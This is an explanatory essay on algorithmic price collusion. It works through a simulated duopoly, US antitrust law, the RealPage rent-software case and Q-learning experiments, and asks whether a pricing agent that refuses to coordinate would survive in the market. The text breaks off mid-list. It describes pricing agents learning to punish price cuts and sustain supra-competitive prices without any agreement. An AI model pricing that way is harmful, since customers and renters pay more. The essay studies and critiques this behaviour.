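# Algorithmic price collusion and whether a pricing agent that refuses to coordinate would survive in the market

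## Price coordination and what it would mean for an agent to refuse it

Algorithmic price collusion occurs when competing firms use pricing software in a way that keeps prices above the competitive level. Hotels and airlines have set prices with software for decades, and petrol stations and online sellers now do so too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Pricing software can coordinate competitors by pooling their private data, as the Justice Department alleged of RealPage, which supplies software to American landlords. It can also learn, without any agreement, that price cuts bring retaliation.

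Suppose a landlord with a few hundred apartments wants a pricing agent, a program that sets rents on its own, and gets two offers. One supplier's agent does whatever raises the landlord's profit. The other supplier sells a conscientious pricing agent, an AI system that sets prices for a firm and refuses to coordinate with rivals because that would harm customers, even when it would raise the firm's profit. Which one does the landlord buy, and does antitrust law, which protects competition, change the answer?

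An agent that refuses to coordinate prices because of the harm to customers differs from one built only to keep its owner out of court. The latter would still coordinate wherever coordination is legal, and much of it is legal.

### The test market

Many of the experiments on pricing agents run in the same simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues used and later researchers copied. It is a duopoly: two firms sell one product each, and each unit costs $1 to make. The products are similar without being identical, so a cheaper firm draws customers away gradually instead of taking all of them at once, and a customer can also buy nothing. With the default settings that Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, use, firm *i* sells

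$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units in each period, and its profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of the product, and the 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers (closer to zero, they become interchangeable). The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The 100 only sets the scale, so it is easiest to picture a hundred potential customers.

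The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no firm can raise its current profit by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of a firm's profit to zero gives a margin over cost of $0.25/(1-s)$, where *s* is the firm's share of the hundred customers. When both firms charge about $1.473, each sells 47.14 units, and the formula gives a margin of 47.3 cents, which matches the price minus the $1 cost. Each firm then earns $22.30 per period.

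The monopoly price is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit, as if one owner set all prices. A single owner keeps the sale when a customer switches from one product to the other, and loses it only when the customer buys neither. The margin therefore becomes 0.25 divided by the share of customers who buy nothing. This gives a price of about $1.925, with each firm selling 36.49 units and earning a profit of 33.75. The price is finite only because customers can choose not to buy. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that without this outside option, the jointly optimal price would rise without limit.

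With the same figures, about 94 of the hundred customers buy at the competitive price, but only 73 buy at the monopoly price. Those 73 pay 45 cents more each, or about $33 in total. The firms together gain only about $23, because they lose the margin they earned on the 21 customers who left. So customers lose more than the firms gain, even before counting what the 21 lost by going without.

Researchers report most results as a profit gain, which places a firm's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level:

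$$\Delta = \frac{\text{profit} - 22.30}{33.75 - 22.30}$$

A firm that earns 28 per period has a profit gain of about 0.5. Profit gain does not rise in proportion to price. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), learning algorithms in this market ended at an average price of $1.646, about 38% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Two firms that both held that price steadily would have a profit gain of about 0.57, because the first few cents above the competitive price add the most profit.

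Profit gain also measures how well the firms do, not how well their customers do. If both firms charged $2.35, each would earn almost exactly 22.30 and the profit gain would be zero, but customers would pay 88 cents more than under competition. A profit gain near zero can therefore result from either competition or poor pricing decisions, and we can distinguish them only by looking at the price.

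### What holds a high price up

The monopoly price lasts only if something deters firms from undercutting it. A firm that cut its price to about $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.925 would earn roughly 41 that period instead of 33.75, and the rival's earnings would drop to about 20.

In explicit collusion, competitors agree on prices, which antitrust law forbids. In tacit collusion, each firm keeps its price high without an agreement because it expects its rivals to retaliate against a price cut. The textbook example is grim trigger, a strategy in which a firm charges the monopoly price until its rival cuts, then charges the competitive price forever. A firm facing such a rival can earn 33.75 every period by holding its price, or about 41 once and 22.30 in every later period by cutting it. Holding is more profitable if the firm values a dollar next period at more than about 39 cents today.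 This threshold is the one-off gain from cutting, about 7.4, divided by the 18.9 difference between profit in the period of the cut and profit in each later period. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40% for the same market and ran their main experiments at 95%, so their algorithms gave future profits far more weight than holding the price requires.

Economists use the word collusion only when a system of rewards and punishments supports the price. Calvano and colleagues insist on this because prices can also rise by mistake. They cite an earlier study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which simple learning algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms cut output below the competitive level, which raises prices, and they cut it even further when they had no memory and no regard for the future. Algorithms like that cannot punish anyone, so they had probably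 failed to learn the best strategy. An agent that refuses to coordinate can likewise set too high a price by mistake.

Other authors distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by the information firms use. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) gives communication through a side channel as the example of explicit collusion and the use of only public market information as the example of tacit collusion. Landlords who feed their actual rents and occupancy into one supplier's software fit neither example neatly, because they may never speak to each other but the software uses nonpublic information.

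### What the law requires

In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three require at least two parties, so a firm that sets its price independently does not violate Section 1, even if the price is high.

The agreement need not be written. According to guidance from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigators can infer one from conduct, for instance when rivals' prices match and no independent business reason explains it. But matching prices alone do not prove an agreement. Wheat farmers' prices rise together after a drought. Petrol stations post their prices on the street and adjust them quickly to avoid losing sales. A shop may match a competitor's discount if it decides to do so independently. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), seven of the nine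 U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a plaintiff's initial complaint must allege more than parallel conduct, such as matching prices. The Federalist Society's summary of the case quotes the opinion: "Without more, parallel conduct does not suggest conspiracy".

Tacit collusion therefore falls outside Section 1. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described it as a process in which firms in a concentrated market reach a monopoly-like price by recognising their shared interests, and called it "not in itself unlawful". The Court also doubted that firms could manage it well, since they would have to rely on ambiguous signals that rivals might misread. Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult, and that this reason disappears when software can coordinate easily.

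### Three different refusals

"Refusing to coordinate" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in what they ask of the landlord.

An agent can refuse to make deals with rivals. If a competitor's agent sends a message proposing that both charge $1.90, the agent turns it down and prices as it would have done anyway. The law already requires this, so the agent gives up only profit that its owner had no right to. The FTC calls a bare agreement to fix prices almost always illegal, and firms cannot defend a proven agreement by showing that the prices were reasonable.

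An agent can refuse to use nonpublic competitor data, meaning rivals' actual prices, occupancy or lease terms that are not publicly visible. Here the law demands something, but in patches:

- RealPage is bound by its own settlement. The Justice Department proposed terms in November 2025 that stop its software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it sets rents, though the company may still train its models on such data once the data are a year old. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that a judge has approved the settlement, which does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing.
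- New York has gone after the landlords as well. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), a state law in force since December 2025 treats it as an unlawful agreement when a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Connecticut has also barred certain rent-setting software, as National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* records.
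- California covers every industry but asks for more proof. Its law of January 2026 reaches a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data only if the algorithm is part of an agreement to restrain trade or someone coerces others into following its prices. Brumfield (2026), in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that it makes no difference whether the data are private or public.

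An agent that refuses to use private data anywhere goes further than the law requires of most American firms. Its owner could still be liable in California, where a shared pricing algorithm can break the law even if it uses only public prices.

Finally, an agent can refuse to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. It sets the price that earns the most now, given what it expects rivals to charge, and does not try to influence what they charge later. Section 1 does not require this of anyone who acts without an agreement. A landlord who buys such an agent may therefore give up profit that would have been legal to keep, so this refusal is the real test of whether an agent with scruples can survive in a market.

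It is also the hardest refusal to identify, because an agent that never punishes will still respond to a price cut. If the rival in the test market cuts its price from $1.925 to $1.66, the agent earns the most in the current period by undercutting it at about $1.55. If both firms keep responding this way, their prices fall to $1.473, the same price that grim trigger imposes as a punishment. For a while, an agent that refuses to punish and one that punishes can therefore look alike. But the refusing agent would not have stayed at $1.925 in the first place, and it also behaves differently afterwards. The punishing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues trained gradually raised their prices again after the punishment, whereas an agent that considers only its current profit has no reason to raise its price first.

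### Why collusion is an unusual test of scruples

The general worry about conscientious software is that the market will eliminate it. A factory that pays to clean its waste water while its competitors dump theirs has higher costs, so it must charge more or earn less, and over time it falls behind. Pricing agents face similar selection pressure, because firms buy, keep and copy some kinds of agent more than others. Riemer and colleagues expect this pressure to work against restraint. They doubt that competition among AI vendors will help, because firms have strong incentives to adopt whatever raises profit, and they warn that firms which hold back from powerful agents "may be competitively disadvantaged". Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon dismiss an algorithm that failed badly at maximising profit. A landlord looking at monthly revenue could think an agent incompetent if it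 earns 22.30 where another might earn 33.75.

But the factory is a poor model for collusion. Its scruple raises its costs, while a pricing agent that refuses to coordinate competes by charging less, which attracts customers. It can do this alone, whereas a colluding agent depends on every rival continuing to coordinate. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Brooke Group* that conspirators "must resist powerful incentives to cheat". It was writing about firms that conspire to sell below cost, but the jump from 33.75 to 41 in the test market shows that firms keeping prices high have the same incentive. When rivals coordinate, an agent that refuses on principle undercuts them just as an opportunist would, at least at first.

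This does not show that the landlord will buy the conscientious agent. The gap between 33.75 and 22.30 is the difference between a market where both firms collude and one where neither does, but a single landlord chooses only one agent, with the rivals' software already in place. If that software keeps its prices high whatever happens, the conscientious agent earns more than the colluding one. If it prices competitively whatever happens, the two agents should earn about the same, because coordination is not possible. Refusing becomes expensive when the rivals' software would have kept prices high alongside a colluding agent but responds to a price cut with a long price war, because the landlord then gets one good period followed by many at the competitive profit.

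## How RealPage's software set rents and what it did to them

RealPage, a Texas company that makes software for running apartment buildings, has three programs for setting rents. AI Revenue Management (AIRM), announced in 2020, is the successor to YieldStar and shares much of its code. RealPage bought the third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017 from the Rainmaker Group, then its main competitor. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates from RealPage's figures that the programs price about 4.2 million apartments. That is about a tenth of American rentals, but roughly 30% of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

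Most of the public detail about how the programs work comes from the Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint gives one side's allegations, though it quotes RealPage's internal documents and sworn testimony at length. RealPage settled before trial, so no court has decided whether the quotations give a fair picture.

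### What landlords fed in

According to the complaint, a landlord who used YieldStar or AIRM agreed to send RealPage data on every apartment, updated nightly. The data included rent after discounts, lease length and the number of people who had visited the building or applied. Rivals could not find most of this online. Listing sites show asking rents for vacant apartments, but not what existing tenants pay when they renew.

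RealPage also set rents using data from landlords who did not use its pricing programs. The licences for its property management software, OneSite, and for two analytics products allowed RealPage to use a landlord's lease records when it priced other landlords' apartments. The Department of Justice says this gave RealPage data on over 16 million apartments, while YieldStar and AIRM priced only about 3 million. RealPage also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and occupancy.

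LRO used much less of this data. Every week, its users typed in competitors' rents, which they found on public websites or got by asking the competitors. A few paid for an extra feature that supplied the results of RealPage's phone surveys. In a 2018 training presentation, RealPage told LRO customers that it could not update competitors' rents for them because that "could be considered price collusion". The Department of Justice argues that YieldStar and AIRM made such updates.

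RealPage disputes the importance of competitors' nonpublic data. The University of Florida's *Data Debate* reports RealPage's claim that customers can remove this data from the software. RealPage has also said that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that it uses pooled, anonymous rents to help estimate how renters respond to a price change.

### How the software arrived at a price

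RealPage trained AIRM's machine-learning models on millions of leases and applications, usually retraining them three or four times a year, and applied the results to every AIRM customer in the country. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, one model estimates the chance that a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment, and two others estimate the chance that a current tenant will renew.

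Every night, YieldStar or AIRM then worked out a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments such as a building's one-bedrooms. The complaint describes roughly these steps:

1. The program picked peer buildings nearby with similar apartments and rents, and calculated the lowest and highest rents among them after discounts.
2. It forecast how many leases the building should have signed by now. If actual leasing was ahead or behind, it recommended a different rent.
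3. If leasing was on track but the peers' rents had moved, it recommended moving with them, so that the floor plan kept its place in the market.
4. To decide how far to move, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent. Where a building had too little history, the program borrowed data from a similar one.

After the manager entered a rent for the floor plan, the program priced each apartment separately. It raised the rent for a good view and sometimes for the lease's end date. If many leases were due to end in the same month, the landlord would have to fill many apartments at once, so the program raised the rent on a lease ending then. It never lowered the rent on a lease ending in a month when few leases ended. With a setting called market seasonality, this adjustment also accounted for when competitors' leases would end, even if the manager had rejected the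 recommended rent. One of the country's largest landlords used the setting at 98% of its properties.

A landlord acting alone would want most of this too. Forecasting vacancies and estimating demand are useful whether or not anyone coordinates. The more telling allegations concern what RealPage called guardrails, special rules that overrode the normal calculation:

| Rule | When it applied | What it did |
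|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Always | Kept the recommended rent from going below the lowest rent among peers, although it could go above the highest |
| Revenue protection | Demand looked too weak to fill the target number of apartments | Lowered the target, which supported a higher rent |
| Sold-out mode | A floor plan had reached its target occupancy | Recommended the highest rent among peers |
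| Governor | The best price for today would bring in less revenue than yesterday's | Recommended the recent average rent |

The hard floor seems to block profitable price cuts, and a rule that does that is hard to explain as a service to the landlord who pays for the software. The Department of Justice also quotes a RealPage data scientist who wrote, about revenue protection, that the model "really wants to reduce rent" but the restriction prevented it.

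Revenue protection could still have an innocent explanation. When a landlord complained in 2023 that rents were not falling despite many vacancies, RealPage replied that the model predicted more revenue from fewer leases at higher rents. A landlord with no interest in its rivals' profits might also prefer that. The governor may have been meant only to keep rents stable, but then it should have limited increases as much as cuts. The Department of Justice (2025) defines the governor more neutrally in the settlement terms, as a limit on how far a recommended rent can rise or fall from the previous day.

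RealPage says its software recommends rent decreases as well as increases. Multifamily Dive also quotes its statement that the software "never recommends that a customer withhold vacant units from the market". That can be literally true even if revenue protection worked as alleged, because the software could keep rents at a level where fewer apartments would lease without telling anyone to withhold them.

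### What happened when a manager disagreed

Landlords asked their property managers to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept a recommendation, keep yesterday's rent or enter a different one. According to the complaint, she could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one by one and write a business reason each time. Preferring another price was not enough, but she could cite construction next door, for example, because the model did not account for it.

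A property manager's reason for rejecting the software's recommended rent went to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's supervisor. Some landlords used their own employees as advisers, but RealPage required those employees to take its certification course. In at least 683 zip codes, the same RealPage adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords.

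Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to match. This gave leasing agents less reason to argue for lower rents to fill empty apartments.

A landlord could skip the morning review by switching on auto-accept. By default, it applied rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch it on with both limits at 0%, so that it accepted nothing. After that, the adviser only had to talk them into raising the limits.

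RealPage said in a June 2024 statement that customers set their own prices and that it does not punish them for rejecting its recommendations, according to the summary in Inman's *RealPage breaks silence on federal price fixing probe into Yardi system* (2024).

Figures for how often landlords followed the software's recommendations vary widely. RealPage wrote in its *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022) that it was "common and expected" for landlords to follow about 80–95% of them. In 2024 the company said that YieldStar and AIRM customers accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. Washington, D.C.'s attorney general claimed that landlords complied over 90% of the time.

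Some of this disagreement may come from the definition of acceptance. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that definition, the Department of Justice reports an average acceptance rate of 40–50% for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. But closeness is a poor measure of influence. If the software recommends a 2% increase and the manager leaves the rent unchanged, her rent is still within 5% of the recommendation. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing what she would have charged without it.

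### What landlords told each other

RealPage held monthly meetings for its pricing customers, many of whom competed with each other. At a YieldStar meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords used the chat to share their plans for renewal increases and discounts. One of them, from Willow Bridge, asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" After press reports about the software in late 2022, RealPage began telling attendees not to discuss prices at the meetings.

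Landlords also exchanged information without RealPage. In September 2020, a director at the landlord Camden asked several competitors about their renewal increases. Camden then raised its cap on renewal increases to get the same gains as LivCor, one of the competitors that had replied. In Minnesota, one property manager declined to share everything because of price-fixing laws. A manager at Cushman & Wakefield who heard about this wrote back "That's a new one!" and offered to keep sharing.

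These accounts are allegations, like the rest of the complaint. But they rely on what people wrote to each other, so they would matter even if the software had worked exactly as RealPage says.

### What happened to rents

The effect on rents is hard to measure because a useful pricing program and a collusive one can both raise them. In a strong market, a landlord with better information notices rising demand sooner and charges more, and landlords who coordinate also charge more. But in a weak market, better information should lead to faster rent cuts, while coordination should keep rents up.

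Calder-Wang and Kim used this difference. They went through old conference surveys, press releases and social media to find which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They combined this with annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They compared adopters with non-adopters in the same city and quality range.

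Landlords that used the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than those that didn't during the recession of 2008–2010, but charged higher rents and filled fewer during the recovery of 2014–2016. The recession result is strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, and some renters paid less because of it.

The same study also found signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only gave landlords better information, wider adoption should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But rising costs in those neighbourhoods could also raise rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They used it to test whether the rents fitted better with each landlord maximising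 its own profit or with all users of the same software maximising their joint profit.

Before RealPage bought LRO in 2017, a model in which landlords using the same software maximized their joint profit fit the data better than one in which each maximized its own. This was true of both YieldStar users and LRO users, but the researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, their test for coordination across the combined group was inconclusive, which they think is consistent with RealPage keeping the two programs separate.

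They estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. They put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to only $1.26 billion. They say they cannot see inside the algorithms and do not know how the coordination came about. Their data stop in 2019, so the study provides no evidence about AIRM.

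White House economists estimated a higher cost, $3.8 billion in 2023, according to UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works*. Spread over the same 4.2 million apartments, that would be about $75 a month each, three times as much. The economists relied on two estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Demand for a building's apartments falls by 4.79% if that building alone raises its rent by 1%, but by only 1.93% if all buildings do, because renters cannot escape the increase by moving next door.

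In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the economists drew a straight line between these two numbers. The more apartments in an area use the software, the closer its landlords get to the 1.93% figure. If a quarter of them use it, the number is

$$4.79 - 0.25 \times (4.79 - 1.93) \approx 4.08$$

By a textbook rule, a seller that maximises profit sets its margin, as a share of the price, at one divided by the price elasticity of the demand it faces. The margin would therefore rise from about 21% of the rent to about 25%, and if costs stayed the same, the rent would go up by about 5%.

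This method assumes that users of the software coordinate and calculates what that would cost, so it is not separate evidence that they do. The Council of Economic Advisers acknowledged that its numbers do not change as rents rise or account for how many more tenants other landlords could house. Renters usually become more sensitive to price as rents rise, so the estimate may be too high. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) explicitly covers only the harm from coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents.

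The tenants' class action has produced settlements worth about $360 million, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. The two sides agreed on that sum without a trial verdict on how much rents had risen, so it does not establish the size of the effect either, and it is weaker evidence than Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate.

### Objections to the evidence

People in the industry reject the cartel claim altogether. The Real Deal's *Industry insiders rebut claims of RealPage rental cartel* (2023) covers a report by Jeffrey Roper and Donald Davidoff, two pioneers of rent-setting software, and the consultant Dom Beveridge. Roper and Davidoff run companies that sell software to landlords, so they have an interest in the outcome.

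RealPage also cites its small market share, saying that landlords use its software for fewer than 10% of American rentals (Fortune, *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*, 2025). But the relevant figure is its share of similar apartments in the same area, because those are the ones a renter chooses between. The White House found that usage varies widely between cities.

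Another objection, made in a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, is that coordinating adds little to landlords' profits when nearly every building is full. A building has a fixed number of apartments, so if a landlord raises rents, tenants can only move to a rival that has room. When few rivals have room, landlords take few tenants from each other even without coordinating. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found an effect of only $25. It is a reason to expect a small overcharge, but it does not show that there was none.

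Pooling data could also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even if each seeks only its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, and are developing a way to separate this effect from that of collusion. Until someone does so convincingly, the $25 is best read as the cost of joint pricing, assuming landlords did price jointly.

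The recession result and the Justice Department's claim that the software resisted rent cuts can both be true, because they concern different periods. Adopters cut their rents faster in 2008–2010, while many of the documents about guardrails date from 2020 or later. RealPage also changed the rules over time, so software that once helped renters in a downturn may have become less helpful later. Until 2022, for example, sold-out mode recommended 95% of the highest rent that the floor plan had recently achieved. It then switched to the highest rent among competitors.

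### Where an agent could have refused

A conscientious pricing agent in RealPage's place could have refused to use rivals' private data. It would have had less information about demand, especially in new buildings with no history. But its refusal would not have kept the landlord's data from competitors, because RealPage also collected data through OneSite. The landlord would also have had to refuse to share that data.

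Refusing private data might not keep a pricing agent from coordinating either. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among LRO users, even though LRO relied mainly on data that landlords entered themselves. The landlords may have got private information by calling each other, or the test may have picked up something else that LRO users had in common. Possibly a shared pricing method was enough, in which case an agent that used only public rents could still have taken part in the coordination.

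With the same data, the agent could also have dropped the hard floor and recommended a cut whenever that would have earned the landlord more. The landlord would have lost nothing by this, at least until its rivals responded. And the agent could have made recommendations as easy to reject as to accept, without asking a manager to justify a lower rent to her supervisor.

Managers had to accept the software's rents before they took effect, which weakened the case that the software itself did the coordinating. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court in the tenants' lawsuit noted that landlords had not fully handed pricing over to the algorithm and that nothing enforced the alleged conspiracy. An agent that set rents on its own would not need a manager's approval, so every rent it chose would take effect.

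At RealPage, people and software seem to have done different parts of the work. If the complaint is right, the software used rivals' rents to price each landlord's apartments every night, which no group of managers could have done by phone for millions of apartments. But people wrote the guardrails, pushed landlords to accept the recommendations and compared plans with competitors. A conscientious agent could have refused to use rivals' rents, but it could not have stopped Camden from asking LivCor about renewals and then raising its cap. If Camden had given the agent only the new cap, the agent could not have known that a competitor had influenced it.

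## How reinforcement-learning agents reach high prices without an agreement

People at RealPage wrote the rules that kept rents up, and landlords compared plans with their competitors. Pricing software that uses reinforcement learning can reach high prices without such rules or discussions. It tries different prices, observes its profit and gradually favours those that earned more.

### Q-learning

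Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, it can face and a column for each price it can charge. In the test market, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 225 states, so the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, arbitrary at first, of the current and future profit from charging that price in that state.

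After each period, the agent corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the price the agent charged, *r* is the profit it earned and *s′* is the next state. The max term is the highest estimate in the row for *s′*, and represents everything the agent expects to earn from then on. The discount factor γ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Tran and Yu (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026) reran Calvano and colleagues' experiment with γ at 0.95 and α at 0.15.

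To see how this can teach an agent not to undercut, suppose both firms charged the monopoly price of $1.925 last period. The agent's table values staying there at 650 and cutting to $1.66 at 660. (For scale, earning the monopoly profit of 33.75 forever is worth 675, and earning the competitive profit of 22.30 forever is worth 446.) The agent cuts and earns 41. Now it is in a new state, where it charged $1.66 and its rival charged $1.925. Suppose the highest estimate in that row is only 500, because the rival answered with low prices on earlier visits. The new evidence values the cut at 41 + 0.95 × 500 = 516, so the estimate becomes

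$$660 + 0.15 \times (516 - 660) = 638.4$$

Cutting the price now has a lower value in the agent's table than keeping it, so the agent keeps its price the next time both prices are $1.925. It does this without any concept of retaliation, because the table records only that a cut tends to lead to states with low profits.

An agent that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never find out whether its other estimates were wrong. So the agent charges a random price with probability ε. In the design that Tran and Yu reran, ε starts at 100% and falls steadily, to about 67% after 100,000 periods and under 2% after a million.

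### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning agents in the test market and ran them until their behaviour settled, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. The agents had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instructions to collude. Their final prices were usually well above the competitive level but somewhat below the monopoly level. In Tran and Yu's rerun, with 100 pairs of agents, the average price was about $1.80, which is 73% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and the average profit gain was 0.86.

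Calvano and colleagues then tested deviations by forcing one trained agent to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and after a few periods of punishment both agents gradually returned to the old price. The agents can do this while remembering only last period's prices because each pair of low prices has its own row in the table, and following the trained tables from those rows brings prices back up.

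Tran and Yu measured how strong the punishment is. For each cent that one agent cut its price, its rival cut 1.30 cents in the next period. If both charge $1.80 and one cuts to $1.61, the other drops to about $1.55. A firm maximising only its current profit would cut just 0.29 to 0.44 cents for each cent, so most of the response goes beyond ordinary competition. Over 16 periods, the agent that cut its price first lost about 19 units of profit, where the competitive profit is 22.30 units per period.

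However, the agents seem to react to any departure from the prices they have settled on, so the punishment is less purposeful than it looks. When Tran and Yu forced an agent to raise its price for one period, which hands customers to the rival, the rival responded with a price cut of similar size. This behavior still makes undercutting unprofitable.

The result is fairly robust within the simulation. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with more firms, but still a substantial amount with three or four. Collusion also persisted when the firms had different costs and when the market changed randomly.

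Timo Klein studied agents that take turns changing their prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), the agents learned Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. An agent that refused to lead prices up would take part in every step of this cycle except the jump. Calvano and colleagues are wary of the turn-taking setup because software can change prices very quickly, and because having to keep a price for two periods may itself make coordination easier.

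### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would distort a comparison of margins before and after adoption. To address this, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

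Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by finding more profitable prices, stations with no rival nearby should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an early draft of the study, Assad reported that margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted it, but increased by 28% when both did.

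One would expect this if high prices require every firm's software to take part. Frick (2026) adds in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which is consistent with agents that learn. But Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which stations had the software and could not see how it worked, so their study does not show that the stations' programs punished price cuts. Tran and Yu cite earlier work showing that software that reacts to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion.

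The markets where only one station adopted the software are the most relevant to refusal. In those markets, a single station without the software was enough to keep margins at their old level across the whole local market. That station was not using an agent designed to refuse collusion, but if a refusing agent had the same effect, it would protect its competitor's customers as well as its own.

### Slow training, unfamiliar rivals and faulty learning

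Critics of the simulations object that Q-learning is far too slow. Frick explains that an agent cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes anyone. Both agents must therefore follow their tables most of the time, which stretches the training to about a million periods, compared with the 67,500 periods of random pricing needed to visit each of the 3,375 cells 20 times. At the German stations' rate of about one price change an hour, a million periods would take about 114 years.

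Newer methods have weakened this objection. Frick trained soft actor-critic agents, which replace the table with neural networks. One network chooses the price and another estimates the profit from any price, so each observation also improves the estimates for nearby prices. These agents also experiment more where their estimates are poor. They could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, though at one price per hour that is about six years, still a long time for a firm to wait. In 36% of Frick's tests, punishment made a one-period price change unprofitable for either firm.

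Firms could speed up learning by training agents in a simulation before using them, but the agents would then meet rivals they had never trained with. According to Carissimo and colleagues, Eschenbaum and co-authors tested this in 2021 by pairing Q-learning agents that had trained separately. The collusion broke down and prices became competitive. Carissimo and colleagues also argue that firms tuning their learning agents independently would end up close to competitive prices.

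Another objection is that the high prices may come from faulty learning. Tran and Yu found a clear case in a simulated financial market, where traders with private information about an asset earn more together if each trades less. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. But when Tran and Yu made one of them trade more, its rival did not react, and the deviation was profitable.

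The cause was random noise in that market. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck, which lowers the agent's estimate of what large orders earn. The agent then stops placing them, so the estimate never recovers. Agents that ignored the future placed even smaller orders, although they had no reason to fear punishment. The effect disappeared once the agents updated their estimates for orders they had not placed, using what those orders would have earned.

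Ordinary pricing software can also set prices too high. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on programs that ignore competitors when estimating demand. Such a program can underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away and therefore overcharge. A landlord's software could make this mistake without anyone coordinating.

### How Tran and Yu test for punishment

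Tran and Yu's audit is meant to separate these cases. They copy a market while it is running, force one agent in the copy to change its price for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Both use the same random numbers, so differences should come from the forced change. If both firms charge $1.81 and the agent in the copy cuts to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 next period in the copy but still $1.81 in the original.

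For the trained pricing agents, they say that a pair enforces its high price if three things are true:

- The price is at least halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level.
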